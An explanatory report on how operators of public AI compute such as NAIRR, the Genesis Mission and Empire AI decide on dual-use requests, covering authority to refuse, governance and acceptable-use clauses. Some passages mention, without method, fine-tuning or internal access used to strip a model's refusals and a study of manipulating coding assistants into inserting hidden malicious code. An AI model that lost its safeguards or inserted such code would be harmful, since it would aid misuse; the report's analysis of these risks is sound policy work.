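# Dual-use requests on public AI infrastructure: how nonprofit and contractor operators decide who gets compute and model access

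## Who runs public AI infrastructure, and what a dual-use request is

Public AI infrastructure is computing equipment, models and data that a government pays for, in whole or in part, so that researchers at many institutions can share them. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, calls the computing part "public compute" and defines it loosely as any initiative that spends government funds to give particular groups access to computing. This includes supercomputers in national laboratories and vouchers for commercial cloud services. Governments fund public compute mainly because chips are expensive. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) observes that universities cannot afford enough of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run modern AI models.

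Governments that fund public AI infrastructure often leave the daily work to another organization. In the United States, a university, a nonprofit or a contractor may be paid to take applications, open accounts and help users. That organization is the operator, and the government body that pays and oversees it is the sponsor. The best-known US program of this kind is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF). Much of what operators receive is harmless. The projects in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* include a model that identifies crop pests, another that plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and a simulator in which AI systems try to untie knots. Occasionally, an application could also help somebody do serious harm, and the operator has to decide how to handle it.

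### What researchers ask for

Researchers ask for four things, and the list of resources that companies and nonprofits pledged to NAIRR, which NSF publishes, has examples of each.

Computing time is the simplest resource to describe. An operator grants it as an allocation, which is a set amount of use for a named project over a fixed period. The researcher supplies the code and data. The chip maker NVIDIA pledged $24 million worth of computing on its cloud platform.

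Hosted access means using a model that stays on the operator's or supplier's machines. The researcher sends in text or data and gets output back, often through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Anthropic offered API access to its Claude model to 10 researchers, all on climate-related projects. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Both companies chose the subject before anyone applied, which can keep difficult requests from coming up, though neither company may have intended this.

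Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on data from the researcher's own field. SambaNova, another chip company, offered a hosted environment for it, so in principle a researcher could adapt a model without taking a copy away.

Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who has a copy can run and alter the model without the maker's involvement. An operator can switch off a hosted model the day something goes wrong, but it cannot recall weights that others already hold. Meta's contribution was to collaborate on research with its Llama models, "consistent with applicable model licenses".

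In the NAIRR pilot, open model weights were easier to get than computing time. Open models were available directly from the website, according to NSF's brochure for users, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, while computing time and API access to certain models required an application. This is sensible because anybody can get an open model elsewhere, and computing is scarce. Nagar and Eaves put NAIRR's whole supply at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, equivalent to roughly 5,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, and judge that too little for the country's researchers. But it means the operator mainly reviews requests for scarce resources, which may not be the requests that carry the most danger.

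### What makes a request dual-use

"Dual use" is an old term for technology with both civilian and military applications, and biologists have long used it for research that others could misuse. For an operator, a dual-use request is a request for computing, model access or release that could serve both legitimate research and serious harm.

The word "serious" is necessary because almost any capable model can be misused a little. A model that writes clear English can write scam letters, for example. Without that word, every application would be dual-use and the label wouldn't help operators tell them apart. The definition also applies to the request and does not depend on the researcher's character. An honest scientist can make a dual-use request, because results get published, accounts get stolen and trained models get passed around.

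Public computing has long had both civilian and military uses. Davies and Vipra write that defense money paid for much of the early development of supercomputers, and that the machines at the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories supported work ranging from climate modeling to nuclear weapons simulation. The dangerous work on those machines was the government's own, whereas an operator today has to learn from application forms what hundreds of outside projects are for.

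### Three kinds of operator

The San Diego Supercomputer Center, part of the University of California San Diego, is responsible for running NAIRR's new operations center under a cooperative agreement with NSF, a type of federal award in which the agency stays closely involved after providing the money. The center will not own most of the machines that NAIRR users work on, but it does own the Expanse supercomputer. Bruch (2024) reports that NSF gave the center $5.3 million to expand Expanse for the NAIRR pilot, with 34 new servers of four H100 GPUs each. For Expanse, the center is therefore also a resource provider, NSF's term for the organization that runs a particular machine or service.

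The Department of Energy owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and a management and operating contractor runs it. Its Frontier machine was the world's first exascale supercomputer, able to perform at least a quintillion (10^18) calculations per second. Outside researchers can apply for time on it through the department's INCITE program. The same organization looks after both the users and the hardware, so there are fewer parties to consult than in NAIRR.

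New York's Economic Development Law defines Empire AI, usually called a consortium, as a not-for-profit corporation created to build and manage a research institute at the University at Buffalo (New York State Senate, *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program*, 2024). The state owns the facility and the corporation operates it. According to Loeb (2024), the law firm that helped set up the corporation, the corporation's first equipment came on loan from the Simons Foundation, a private charity.

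The University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) describes Empire AI, a $500 million program. Its first machine supported more than 130 projects. More than 300 were waiting for the second, a $40 million system called Beta, when it opened fully in August 2026. A permanent facility should follow by the end of 2027.

Empire AI's board has 16 members, 14 of them voting, and Empire AI reports that representatives of its member institutions sit on it. Applicants' employers therefore help govern the body that decides on their requests. This could help with a worrying request, since a university knows its own scientists, but it also gives the board an interest in approving requests.

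A new NSF program for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs will add more operators. Partnerships that include state and local governments will build the hubs, and some hubs will probably have much less experience than San Diego or Oak Ridge when they receive their first dual-use request.

### NAIRR, from plan to operations center

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NSF, in consultation with the White House science office, to form a task force to plan NAIRR. Its 12 members, drawn equally from government, universities and private organizations, started work in June 2021. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a $2.6 billion program over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources. An independent "Operating Entity" would manage daily business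 for $55 million to $65 million a year, under a program office in a single federal agency, and separate resource providers would run most of the hardware.

The Task Force did think about safeguards, mostly with other dangers in mind. Its summary recommends the "Five Safes", a framework that covers projects, people, settings, data and outputs, and it divides the system into an open zone and a secure zone that can hold legally protected data. The Operating Entity and an ethics board would develop criteria for judging proposed research "from a privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties perspective". Somebody whose medical records might leak is well looked after in this scheme. Somebody who might fall ill from a virus designed with the system's help is not, or at least not by name. ("Safe projects" could stretch that far if an operator wanted it to.)

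The plan included the option of a quicker pilot, which NSF launched in January 2024 with companies, nonprofits and other federal agencies. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), NSF's solicitation for a permanent operator, counted over 400 research teams and educators in the pilot's first 18 months. By September 2026, NSF was reporting over 800 research projects and more than 25 private-sector partners. San Diego's figure of about 900 includes educators as well as research teams.

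The solicitation offered a single award of up to $35 million for up to five years. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced on September 1, 2026 that NSF had awarded San Diego the full $35 million over five years to establish and run the NAIRR Operations Center. San Diego's partner is the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin. The two centers will coordinate the resource providers, build one national portal, support users and take over suitable functions from the pilot.

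That comes to $7 million a year on average, roughly an eighth of the low end of what the Task Force wanted for its Operating Entity. The comparison is a little unfair, because the jobs differ and separately funded pilot teams still do part of the work. Even so, any proposal for the operator to vet every project in depth should account for this budget.

When the solicitation came out, the pilot teams managed the review of requests. Under the solicitation's timetable, the new center has 12 months to submit a plan for allocations and user support, and 24 months to complete whatever transfer NSF approves. The people who read NAIRR applications may therefore change before about September 2028. NSF will not pay the center to buy or run the main hardware, or to hold the competitions to select which resources join.

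The solicitation calls for the center to establish "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources" while emphasizing openness, reciprocity and transparency. Security and openness often conflict when a request is dual-use, though not when it is for a crop-pest model, and the center has to work out with its sponsor much of what "appropriate" means.

NAIRR may appear under a different name. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence", and NSF is revising its communications to match, according to its *Super Intelligence* page. *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026) expands the initials as "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing", but the $35 million award is the same one.

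### Five parties to a decision

The principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, makes the request and is responsible for everyone on the team. Up to five organizations have a stake in the reply.

| Party | What it does | Example in NAIRR |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pays the operator and oversees it | NSF, through its program management office |
| Operator | Runs access day to day | San Diego, with the Texas center |
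| Resource provider | Owns or runs a particular machine or service | NVIDIA, for its cloud platform |
| Model supplier | Made the model and sets its license or terms of use | Meta, for Llama |
| Home institution | Employs the researcher | The applicant's university |

The four parties involved in a request know different things about it. The home institution knows the scientist and the laboratory. The supplier has tested the model and may have a fair idea of how it could be misused, while the resource provider can see which jobs run on its machine. The operator has the application and may have little else. Each of them can refuse something, but what each can legally refuse depends on the contracts between them.

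The parties also overlap. San Diego is both an operator and a resource provider, and it belongs to a university whose researchers may apply. When they do, the university is also the home institution, so a rule requiring the operator to "check with the home institution" would have the university checking with itself.

### Three invented requests

The three requests below are invented. Each resembles real work, and each puts the operator in a different position.

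**Request A (invented).** A university biologist asks for computing time to train a protein model on viral sequences. Such a model learns patterns in chains of amino acids, much as a language model learns patterns in text, and can then predict the effects of changing a chain. The biologist wants to know which mutations would let a virus escape existing vaccines, so that vaccine makers can prepare. Someone else could use the trained model to pick those mutations on purpose. The nearest real case is benign. Hoke describes a San Diego laboratory whose models led to a major discovery about how the COVID-19 virus enters human cells. That laboratory is now starting to use the National Data Platform, a separate NSF-funded service. Request A has no outside model supplier because the project trains its own model. It will produce a new set of weights, which the biologist will probably want to publish.

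**Request B (invented).** A computer security group asks for hosted access to a strong coding model, to find flaws in widely used software and study how an attacker would exploit them. Finding a flaw takes much the same work whether the finder means to report it or use it. NAIRR has supported related research. According to NSF, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. In Request B, the model belongs to a company with its own terms of use, so the company could refuse the project even if the operator approved it.

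**Request C (invented).** A team asks to examine the internal workings of a large open model, one whose weights anybody can download, to make such systems easier to understand. Ordinary hosted access isn't enough, because the team needs to read, and sometimes change, the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. It also needs a machine large enough to hold the whole model. Somebody could use the same access to learn how to switch off a model's trained refusals. A real project, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, uses NAIRR resources and a cluster called DeltaAI to let US researchers explore the internal computations of large language models. Request C looks like the easiest of the three to approve, since the weights are already public and the operator would add only the machinery. How much difference the machinery makes depends on who else could have paid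 for it.

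## Settling who has the authority to refuse a request

An operator may want to refuse Request A, the biologist's plan to train a protein model on viral sequences, or at least pause and consult someone. Its authority to do either depends on its agreement with the sponsor, the sponsor's policies, and the terms that resource providers and model suppliers attached to what they lent. Most of these documents deal with budgets, deadlines and computer security, so the operator may have to infer its authority from clauses written for other purposes.

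Operators and their reviewers often turn down applications because computing is scarce and some projects are badly planned or ask for the wrong machine. Those reasons don't apply to a project that is eligible, well designed and needs little computing time, but could also help somebody make a virus more dangerous. An uneasy reviewer could quietly give it a low score for scientific merit, but the applicant would never learn the real reason and couldn't answer it, and the next reviewer might not be uneasy at all. It is better for the operator to have an explicit power to refuse a project because of the danger it poses, and to know where that power comes from.

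### What NSF gave San Diego

The NAIRR Operations Center is a good first case because NSF published a long solicitation for it (NSF 25-546). An NSF award consists of the award notice, the budget, the applicant's proposal, the standard conditions, and any other NSF document that the notice incorporates. If San Diego's proposal described how to handle dangerous requests, and the award notice refers to that proposal without changing it, the description is now part of the award. NSF also planned special conditions setting out its own responsibilities and the center's, and a lawyer would probably look there first.

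NSF warns applicants that only a Grants and Agreements Officer can commit the agency, and that nobody should infer a commitment from discussions with a program officer. The warning is about money, but an operator would be in a similar position if it refused a well-connected professor's project because somebody at NSF had sounded supportive of the refusal. The operator would do well to get that support in writing.

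The solicitation doesn't mention misuse or dual use, and it provides for no ethics board. Its closest thing to a power to refuse is the center's duty to establish security requirements for "users, partners, and resources". That list omits projects, which come first in the NAIRR Task Force's Five Safes. Under the Five Safes, somebody reviews and approves each project as well as the people working on it. The biologist in Request A could be an honest user at a respectable university, working on a well-protected machine. The project could then meet all the requirements for users, partners and resources, and it would go ahead.

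On a more generous reading, the center might require any user who trains a model on data from dangerous viruses to show that their home institution has approved the work. This rule would apply to users but in practice screen projects. But NSF wanted a leadership team with experience in cybersecurity and research security to write the requirements, and "research security" usually means protecting research from theft and undisclosed foreign influence. NSF did not ask for expertise in viruses. The narrow reading is probably closer to what NSF had in mind, though the text doesn't rule out the generous one.

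NSF gave the center clearer authority over data. The center determines the criteria for datasets that NAIRR includes, in consultation with NSF's program office and others. NSF lists metadata standards, documentation and use cases as examples, and allows for "other criteria". The center could probably write a criterion to keep a collection of dangerous viral sequences out of the catalog, but that wouldn't stop the biologist from supplying the same sequences.

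The center has less control over machines and models. Because it doesn't run the main hardware or select new resources, it can't switch off that hardware or keep a risky model out of NAIRR by not selecting it.

### Who reads the applications now

The center does not currently decide on applications. Bruch does not list reviewing requests among its duties, though this may be one of the pilot functions that the center will later take over. According to the NAIRR Pilot, an Allocations Working Group manages requests and carries out the review procedures. A Pilot Program Management Office, made up of federal agency representatives, sets the allocation policies. A Steering Committee of the agencies that contribute resources selects the office's members, advises the office and reviews its activities.

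Federal officials are therefore best placed to add a rule about dangerous projects, and they could do so without waiting for San Diego. The center could propose a power to hold or refuse dangerous requests in the plan for allocations and user support that it must submit to NSF by about September 2027. NSF will let the center propose new methods and new teams, a continued role for the existing teams, or some of each. But the program office has to approve any transition, which must then take at least six months. If the center takes the full 12 months allowed for the plan, it could finish taking over the review in about March 2028 at the earliest.

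The center also owed NSF a Project Execution Plan, including a strategic operations plan, three months after the award, around the beginning of December 2026. That plan may give an earlier sign of what the center intends.

Waiting for a sponsor's rule has advantages. ACCESS is another NSF program through which researchers apply for time on advanced computing systems. In September 2025, ACCESS (2025) announced that principal investigators must have an affiliation with a US-based institution and that all users must use an institutional email address. The program made the change to align with NSF guidance and did not cancel existing allocations. Staff who turn someone away under this rule don't have to judge whether the person is dangerous, and they can cite NSF guidance as the reason. A rule about dual-use projects would be much harder to apply, but it would give the operator the same kind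 of backing.

### What the Task Force wanted instead

The NAIRR Task Force proposed a much fuller structure. A Steering Committee of deputy or assistant secretaries from the agencies with the largest stake in AI research would set NAIRR's direction. A Program Management Office of 8 to 10 dedicated federal staff, whose expertise would include ethics, would carry out the committee's wishes. At least four boards, including an Ethics Advisory Board, would advise the Operating Entity.

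Under this design, the Operating Entity would have written the privacy and civil rights criteria for judging research and submitted them to the Program Management Office. The Steering Committee would have reviewed the criteria, and the Operating Entity would have published them on the NAIRR website. An operator that refused a project could then have cited a published criterion that senior government officials had already seen. The same process would have worked for criteria on biological or cyber misuse, but nobody drafted any.

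Authority over individual requests was more divided. The NAIRR Task Force wanted participating agencies to award NAIRR credits directly to researchers, with the Operating Entity only making sure that each agency stayed under its cap. It also wanted the Operating Entity to run a separate peer-review track. The entity's staff would handle "startup" requests, worth roughly $1,000 of computing, in less than two weeks, and it would organize quarterly panels to review larger requests.

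So the operator could have refused Request A on its own track but not on the agencies' track. A biologist whom the Operating Entity turned down could have gone to a sympathetic agency and come back with credits for the same machines. The plan did let the operator offer a smaller award or a different resource instead of refusing. Either could be useful with a dual-use request, since the operator may only want the work done on a more closely supervised machine.

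The plan also based the amount of review on the amount of computing, which is a poor guide to how much harm a project could do. Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one, so a worrying project could fit under a small cap. Some services, such as downloading models from a repository, would not have needed credits.

The Ethics Advisory Board could not have filled these gaps. The Operating Entity would have chosen its six to eight members, with input from the federal side, and the board would have reported to the Operating Entity's management. The plan gave the board no veto and required only two meetings a year, which is too few for someone who expects an answer in two weeks. Its job did include advising on AI "risks and blind spots" and evaluating how researchers used the resources, so it might have helped by noticing that requests like A were coming and asking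 for criteria to deal with them.

Much of the structure the Task Force proposed now exists in reduced form. NAIRR has a federal program office and an operations center that does part of the Operating Entity's job. It also has a Steering Committee, but the pilot's version mainly appoints, advises and reviews, while the Task Force wanted one that also approved the budget and the choice of operator. San Diego is to set up a User Forum with an elected board, which resembles the Task Force's User Committee. The NAIRR Pilot lists no ethics board, and the solicitation does not ask San Diego to create one, though NSF has left open the option of forming an advisory board for the whole program.

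The 2023 plan also bears on the conditions an operator may attach to an approval. Suppose San Diego offered the biologist computing time on condition that the trained model stayed private. The NAIRR Task Force wanted the operator to reinforce the expectation that data, code and publications from federally funded research be public as far as possible. It also wanted open source to be the norm for products developed with federal money, with exceptions for certain small businesses and for protected data. A university's model of viral proteins, trained on public sequences, fits neither exception. The plan is advice and does not bind NSF, and "as far as possible" leaves some room. But an operator that wants to require secrecy should get its sponsor's agreement first, because it would be going against the usual direction of federal science policy.

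### National laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The chain of command at a national laboratory is shorter, since the contractor has only the discretion its Department of Energy contract allows. For government-owned machines, the NAIRR Task Force recommended sending NAIRR researchers through the existing approval process, so the owner could still refuse a project that NAIRR favored.

The Genesis Mission, the department's program to speed up science with AI, extends this arrangement to a much larger system. President Trump created it on November 24, 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order directs the Secretary of Energy to set up and run a platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers with scientific models, datasets, AI agents and tools for automated experiments. The platform must serve fields that include biotechnology and nuclear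 energy, so dual-use requests are close to certain.

The order is far more explicit about access than NSF's solicitation. The Secretary must ensure that the platform meets security requirements, including those on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. Collaborators from outside the government must go through "uniform and stringent" processes to get access to data, including compliance with export controls. The Secretary must also establish procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users and collaborators. A laboratory contractor that refuses somebody under these procedures can expect the department to support the refusal.

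But the order leaves the procedures for the department to write. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in their legal commentary, *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, that the order does not settle who can use the platform, how to vet them, or whether the platform will be open to science in general. They add that an executive order can't create new legal authority or new funding. When they wrote in December 2025, the White House had not finished replacing a withdrawn federal policy on dual-use biological research, so the department was building its platform without rules for some of the riskiest work on it.

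The order's vetting focuses on people, much like NSF's security requirements for San Diego. It would catch someone with a false identity or a troubling affiliation, but it might miss a respected virologist with a dangerous idea. The order does require participating agencies to use the platform for research aligned with a list of national challenges, but the list includes biotechnology, so Request A would probably qualify.

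The Department of Energy has so far avoided most hard cases by letting few people in. The American Science Cloud, which links models, data and computing across the department's laboratories, is a central part of the Genesis platform. *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026), a presentation from May 2026, described access as limited to the department's laboratories and controlled by an approved list. The American Science Cloud's later *Frequently Asked Questions* instead limited access to teams that had a first-phase Genesis award and had been approved to use the Model Access Gateway, the service that connects them to AI models, including commercial ones. The department tells award winners where to apply for that approval. According to the American Science Cloud, a project's principal investigator requests the project and approves access for its members.

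This puts the main decision at the funding stage, where the department can refuse a dangerous project by not funding it. The platform's operator only meets teams that the sponsor has already chosen. Sokhansanj and Arnold expected a start like this, with federal researchers and a small group of partners, and expected access to become much harder to manage if the platform grew. One of their examples is a private scientist who combines a federal model with independent laboratory work. Federal rules clearly govern federally funded research, but they may not cover this scientist's laboratory. If they don't, refusing access to the model could be the government's only control.

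The Secretary of Energy is responsible for the platform, but it is also less clear than the order suggests who is in charge from day to day. ESnet's *How the Genesis Mission’s American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026) names Georgia Tourassi, an associate laboratory director at Oak Ridge, as leader of the American Science Cloud project. Oak Ridge's staff answer to the department through a contract, so the arrangement is similar to San Diego's, except that the President has ordered the department to set the rules.

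### A state can start from its own law

New York took another route with Empire AI, which gets its authority from state law. The corporation's board could presumably adopt a rule on dual-use requests at its next meeting, without waiting for a federal program office. It is less clear what existing policy that rule would add to. Nagar and Eaves wrote in August 2025 that the state's leading universities get computing through Empire AI for certain "responsible AI research", and that public details were limited. The word "responsible" could be a starting point for refusing some projects, or it could have been chosen only because it sounds good.

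California was at an earlier stage when Nagar and Eaves wrote. A state bill, SB 53, proposed a public computing cluster called CalCompute for researchers and startups, but it gave no specifics and only set up a commission to study the cluster. That early stage is a good time to decide who may refuse a request, because once a cluster has donors, a waiting list and a few famous users, any new power to refuse will look aimed at one of them.

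### How much to leave to the operator

The main arguments for letting the operator decide are expertise and speed. The NAIRR Task Force wanted an organization outside government because the work needs a stable, highly trained staff and because an independent body can make agreements more flexibly. It also wanted the operator's leaders to allocate 5 to 10 percent of NAIRR's resources at their own discretion, so that they could respond to an emergency such as COVID-19. Request A might arrive during such an emergency, and a committee of deputy secretaries won't read it within the week. If the operator can't decide, the reviewers who score scientific merit may end up deciding by default.

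However, the operators' expertise is in running computers. San Diego's staff can tell whether a protein model will fit on a given machine, but they may have no idea whether its output would help someone build a pathogen. They can ask a virologist, but then the operator's own knowledge no longer justifies its discretion.

Accountability is a harder problem. The Task Force conceded that running NAIRR inside a single federal agency would make ownership, authority and responsibility clear, but rejected the idea because one agency would tend to neglect researchers whom other agencies support. Under the arrangement NSF chose, a university would be the one to refuse a researcher on grounds of danger, and it might well compete with the researcher's own university for grants and staff. The center reports to NSF and will hear complaints through the User Forum, but the solicitation does not describe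 how a refused applicant could have the decision reviewed.

The operator also has conflicting incentives. It would be publicly linked to an outbreak if a project it approved contributed to one, but nobody would find out if a project it refused would have led to a better vaccine. That should make it too cautious. But NSF's suggested measures of the center's success include users and students served, geographic reach, discoveries, patents, startups and publications, none of which increases when the center refuses a request. NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months, and a possible five-year renewal depends partly on how well it performs.

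These pressures won't cancel out neatly. An operator under both of them is likely to approve most dual-use requests, which look routine, and refuse the few with an alarming word in the title, even though how alarming a title sounds is only loosely related to how dangerous the project is. Request A would get attention because its title contains "viral". Request C might not, because it sounds like an academic exercise, although it could teach somebody how to remove a model's refusals.

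NSF says the technical representatives of NAIRR's private partners are also directly involved in allocating what the partners contribute. San Diego has no budget to replace a major partner that leaves. The sums are larger in the Genesis Mission. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access, tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of language models) and other help. The Senate's draft budget for fiscal 2027 would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices. The two figures cover different things and probably different periods, but they give a rough idea of how much the program depends on its partners.

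The American Science Cloud also has an Industry Council of ten firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, alongside a Science Council of laboratory staff. Nothing suggests that the Industry Council rules on individual projects, but through it the people running the platform regularly meet the companies whose goodwill they need.

A supplier's objection can be a good reason to refuse. The company behind the coding model in Request B may know that the model is unusually good at attacking software. But the company might also object because the security group's findings would embarrass it, and the operator would have trouble telling these reasons apart. An operator that depends on the company will be tempted not to ask. Public infrastructure was supposed to give researchers some independence from the companies. Researchers lose some of that independence when an operator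 accepts a supplier's objection without question, and the loss grows with the share of the infrastructure that is on loan.

An operator should probably be able to put any request on hold immediately, because a delay is easy to reverse and somebody has to be able to act quickly. An unlimited power to refuse is harder to justify. It would be safer to limit refusals to grounds that the sponsor has approved and published, as the Task Force wanted for its own criteria, and to require the operator to record whether a supplier asked for the refusal. San Diego could ask NSF for this arrangement in its allocations plan.

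### Who can say no in December 2026

The table below applies the public documents to the main kinds of request. Where the documents don't settle a point, the table gives the most likely reading. A contract between the parties could change any entry.

| Request | Who approves it | Who else can refuse or veto it | What the operator can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time through the NAIRR pilot (Requests A and C) | Allocations Working Group, under federal policies | Federal program office, by changing the policies; probably the resource provider, for its own machine | San Diego can set security requirements for users but does not yet review applications |
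| Time on a national laboratory's machine | The Energy Department's own programs, such as INCITE | The department, as owner | The contractor can refuse what its contract allows |
| Hosted access to a company's model through NAIRR (Request B) | Allocations Working Group, with the company involved | The company, under its terms of use | San Diego can't overrule the company |
| An open model from the NAIRR website | Nobody, as there is no application | The model's maker can set license terms | San Diego may be able to remove the listing once it runs the portal |
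| Models on the Genesis platform | The Energy Department chooses the teams; they then need approval for the Model Access Gateway | The supplier of a commercial model, under its terms | Platform staff apply the department's access rules |
| Time on Empire AI's machines | The Empire AI corporation | New York State, by changing the law | The board can probably set its own grounds for refusal |

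## Writing the acceptable-use policy

An acceptable-use policy is the set of rules a researcher must accept before using a shared computing system. Most researchers probably click through it without reading much, but it matters for dual-use requests because it lets an operator tell every user in advance which work is off limits and point to the rule if it later stops a project. San Diego has to set security requirements for NAIRR's users, and a policy of this kind is the obvious place for them.

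San Diego has many existing policies it could copy. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) covers the academic machines on which ACCESS allocates time. Several Energy Department facilities publish their own rules, including OLCF (the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which houses the Frontier supercomputer), INL (Idaho National Laboratory) and NERSC (the department's computing center at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory). NLR's *Appropriate Use Policy* covers the machines of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The National Research Platform, a set of shared machines based at UC San Diego, has a short draft. San Diego could also draw on FABRIC, an NSF-funded testbed for network experiments.

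| Policy | Version or date | Weapons or military use | Publishing results | Duties of the principal investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | 1.4, December 9, 2025 | No clause | Time is for "open research intended for publication" | Vet project members and make sure they follow the rules |
| OLCF | 12.10, probably October 2012 | Bars weapons design | "Best efforts" to publish | Know whether the project generates prohibited data |
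| NLR | February 5, 2026 | Bars weapons design | No clause | Make sure the team follows the rules |
| INL | Undated | No clause | "Best efforts" to publish | None beyond those of any user |
| NERSC | 3.1, January 1, 2019 | Bars all military and defense use | Open research only, no proprietary results | None spelled out, though investigators may review use |
| National Research Platform | Draft 0.1, undated | No clause | Only an acknowledgment | None |
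| FABRIC | November 10, 2025 | No clause | No clause | Answer for all the project's data |

The date for Oak Ridge is a guess based on its version numbering, since newer policies on the same page are numbered 20.02 and 21.08, which look like years and months.

### What the clauses forbid

The weapons clause, which looks like the natural tool for a dual-use request, is oddly worded because it lists an activity, designing weapons, among kinds of information. Under the heading "Prohibited Data", OLCF forbids people to use its machines to "store, manipulate, or remotely access any national security information". Its examples are classified information, two kinds of controlled nuclear information, and "the design or development of nuclear, biological, or chemical weapons".

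The drafters were probably more concerned with keeping secrets off open research machines than with how the research could affect the world. NLR, which has a similar list, rates its systems "low" on the federal scale of security needs, so a classified file does not belong on them. INL has a sentence that starts like NLR's but ends after classified information. The biologist in Request A could use only public viral sequences and argue that none of them are national security information. NLR's clause is a little harder to avoid because it omits "national security information" and adds radiological weapons.

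The wording also dates back to at least 2008, when NCCS, the Oak Ridge center that runs these systems, had nearly the same clause. NERSC had it in a 2012 user form before switching to a ban on military use. ARCC, the University of Wyoming's computing group, has the same text as NLR, including the capital letters. Copying a clause that works is sensible, but nobody wrote this one with AI models in mind.

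Bans on other data are easier to apply because it is clear whether a file contains, for example, patient records. The National Research Platform and FABRIC bar student records and health data, but public viral sequences fall into neither category. NLR is less strict about export-controlled software and technical data, which users may bring in with prior written approval.

Almost every policy also requires users to obey the law. ACCESS forbids "any unlawful purpose", and GÉANT's *Acceptable Use Policy*, a template from the European research network organization, limits use to "lawful purposes". These clauses cover building a biological weapon, which is a crime in the United States, but they don't cover lawful research with dangerous results, which accounts for most of the hard requests. GÉANT's *Acceptable Use Policy and Conditions of Use* tells operators not to change the core wording but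 lets them add clauses that narrow acceptable use. An operator using such a template can therefore add a rule on dangerous research without rewriting the rest.

### "Open research intended for publication"

ACCESS awards computing time for "open research intended for publication", education and training. This keeps private companies from using public machines as cheap computing. It also offers some protection against misuse, because a person with a secret purpose has to invent a publishable one, and other scientists eventually see the results.

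But the rule causes trouble when honest researchers find something they shouldn't publish. Suppose the biologist's model identifies a few mutations that would defeat every current vaccine. The biologist could tell vaccine makers privately and leave the list out of the paper. Whether that breaks the policy depends on its wording. "Intended for publication" describes the purpose of the research and probably doesn't require every result to appear. "Best efforts", the wording at Oak Ridge and Idaho, also leaves some room. The terms for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, are stricter. Results "must be released publicly" unless the parties have agreed otherwise, for example in a contract for industrial use (LUMI, 2026). A biologist using LUMI would be wise to get that agreement before starting.

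None of these clauses mentions model weights, so a researcher could publish a paper about a model and keep its weights private without obviously breaking any of them, although a sponsor that expects open data and code might object. An operator can remove the doubt by adding that the publication rule allows researchers to withhold a dangerous detail if they tell the operator they are doing so.

### Leaving the judgment to the user

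Under OLCF's policy, investigators and users are "strictly responsible for knowing" whether their project generates prohibited data. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *IT Access Agreement for ALCF Addendum* (2026) makes the investigator or a proxy responsible for overseeing use. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, go further by making the user "wholly responsible" for compliance with export-control and national security law, including for the project's output. "The user" here means the researcher's institution. By clicking "accept", the researcher warrants that they have the authority to bind the institution, which a postdoc may not have.

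The burden belongs on the researcher, who knows more about the project than anyone at the computing center, and this way nobody at the center has to judge the virology. It also costs little, which matters because San Diego's budget is too small to vet every project in depth, and most will have to run largely on trust. If a researcher lies about the work, the operator can act on that violation without first proving that the work was dangerous.

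An honest researcher can easily give the wrong answer. The biologist in Request A reads "biological weapons", thinks about vaccines, and correctly concludes that the project is not designing a weapon. Applicants also want the computing time and may never have been trained in how others could misuse their results. Someone who does want a weapon will accept the policy too, so the clause stops very few people from either group and is mainly useful for justifying action afterwards.

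The US policies in the table give researchers little guidance on results that turn out to be more dangerous than expected. Depending on the system, users must report stolen passwords or misuse, but no rule requires them to report an alarming result from an honest project, which is neither a security breach nor misuse.

INL has a more useful rule, which requires users to get approval before their work changes from what they described when they asked for an account. Its example is a user who moves from density functional theory, a way of calculating how electrons behave, to astrophysics. The same rule would require a biologist to ask before moving from predicting the effects of mutations to designing new viral proteins, even if the biologist saw no danger in the change. The rule depends on a specific initial description, because one like "machine learning for virology" would cover nearly anything.

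### Four cases that AI raises

**Removing a model's safeguards.** A researcher can fine-tune an open model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. No clause in the table directly forbids this. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* lists fine-tuning among the machine-learning work that the university permits and encourages if it follows the standard rules. Bans on circumventing security controls don't help much either. ACCESS's ban protects the controls of ACCESS and its resource providers, which don't include a downloaded model's refusals.

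The closest match to a rule against removing a model's safeguards is in the National Research Platform's draft policy, which bars use that violates the terms of "software or data" brought onto its machines. That phrase surely covers model weights. But the clause only helps if the model's license forbids removing safeguards, so the supplier decides what the operator can prohibit under it. The gap matters more on this platform than on most because it also offers researchers hosted language models under the same policy, according to UW–Madison's *National Research Platform (NRP)*.

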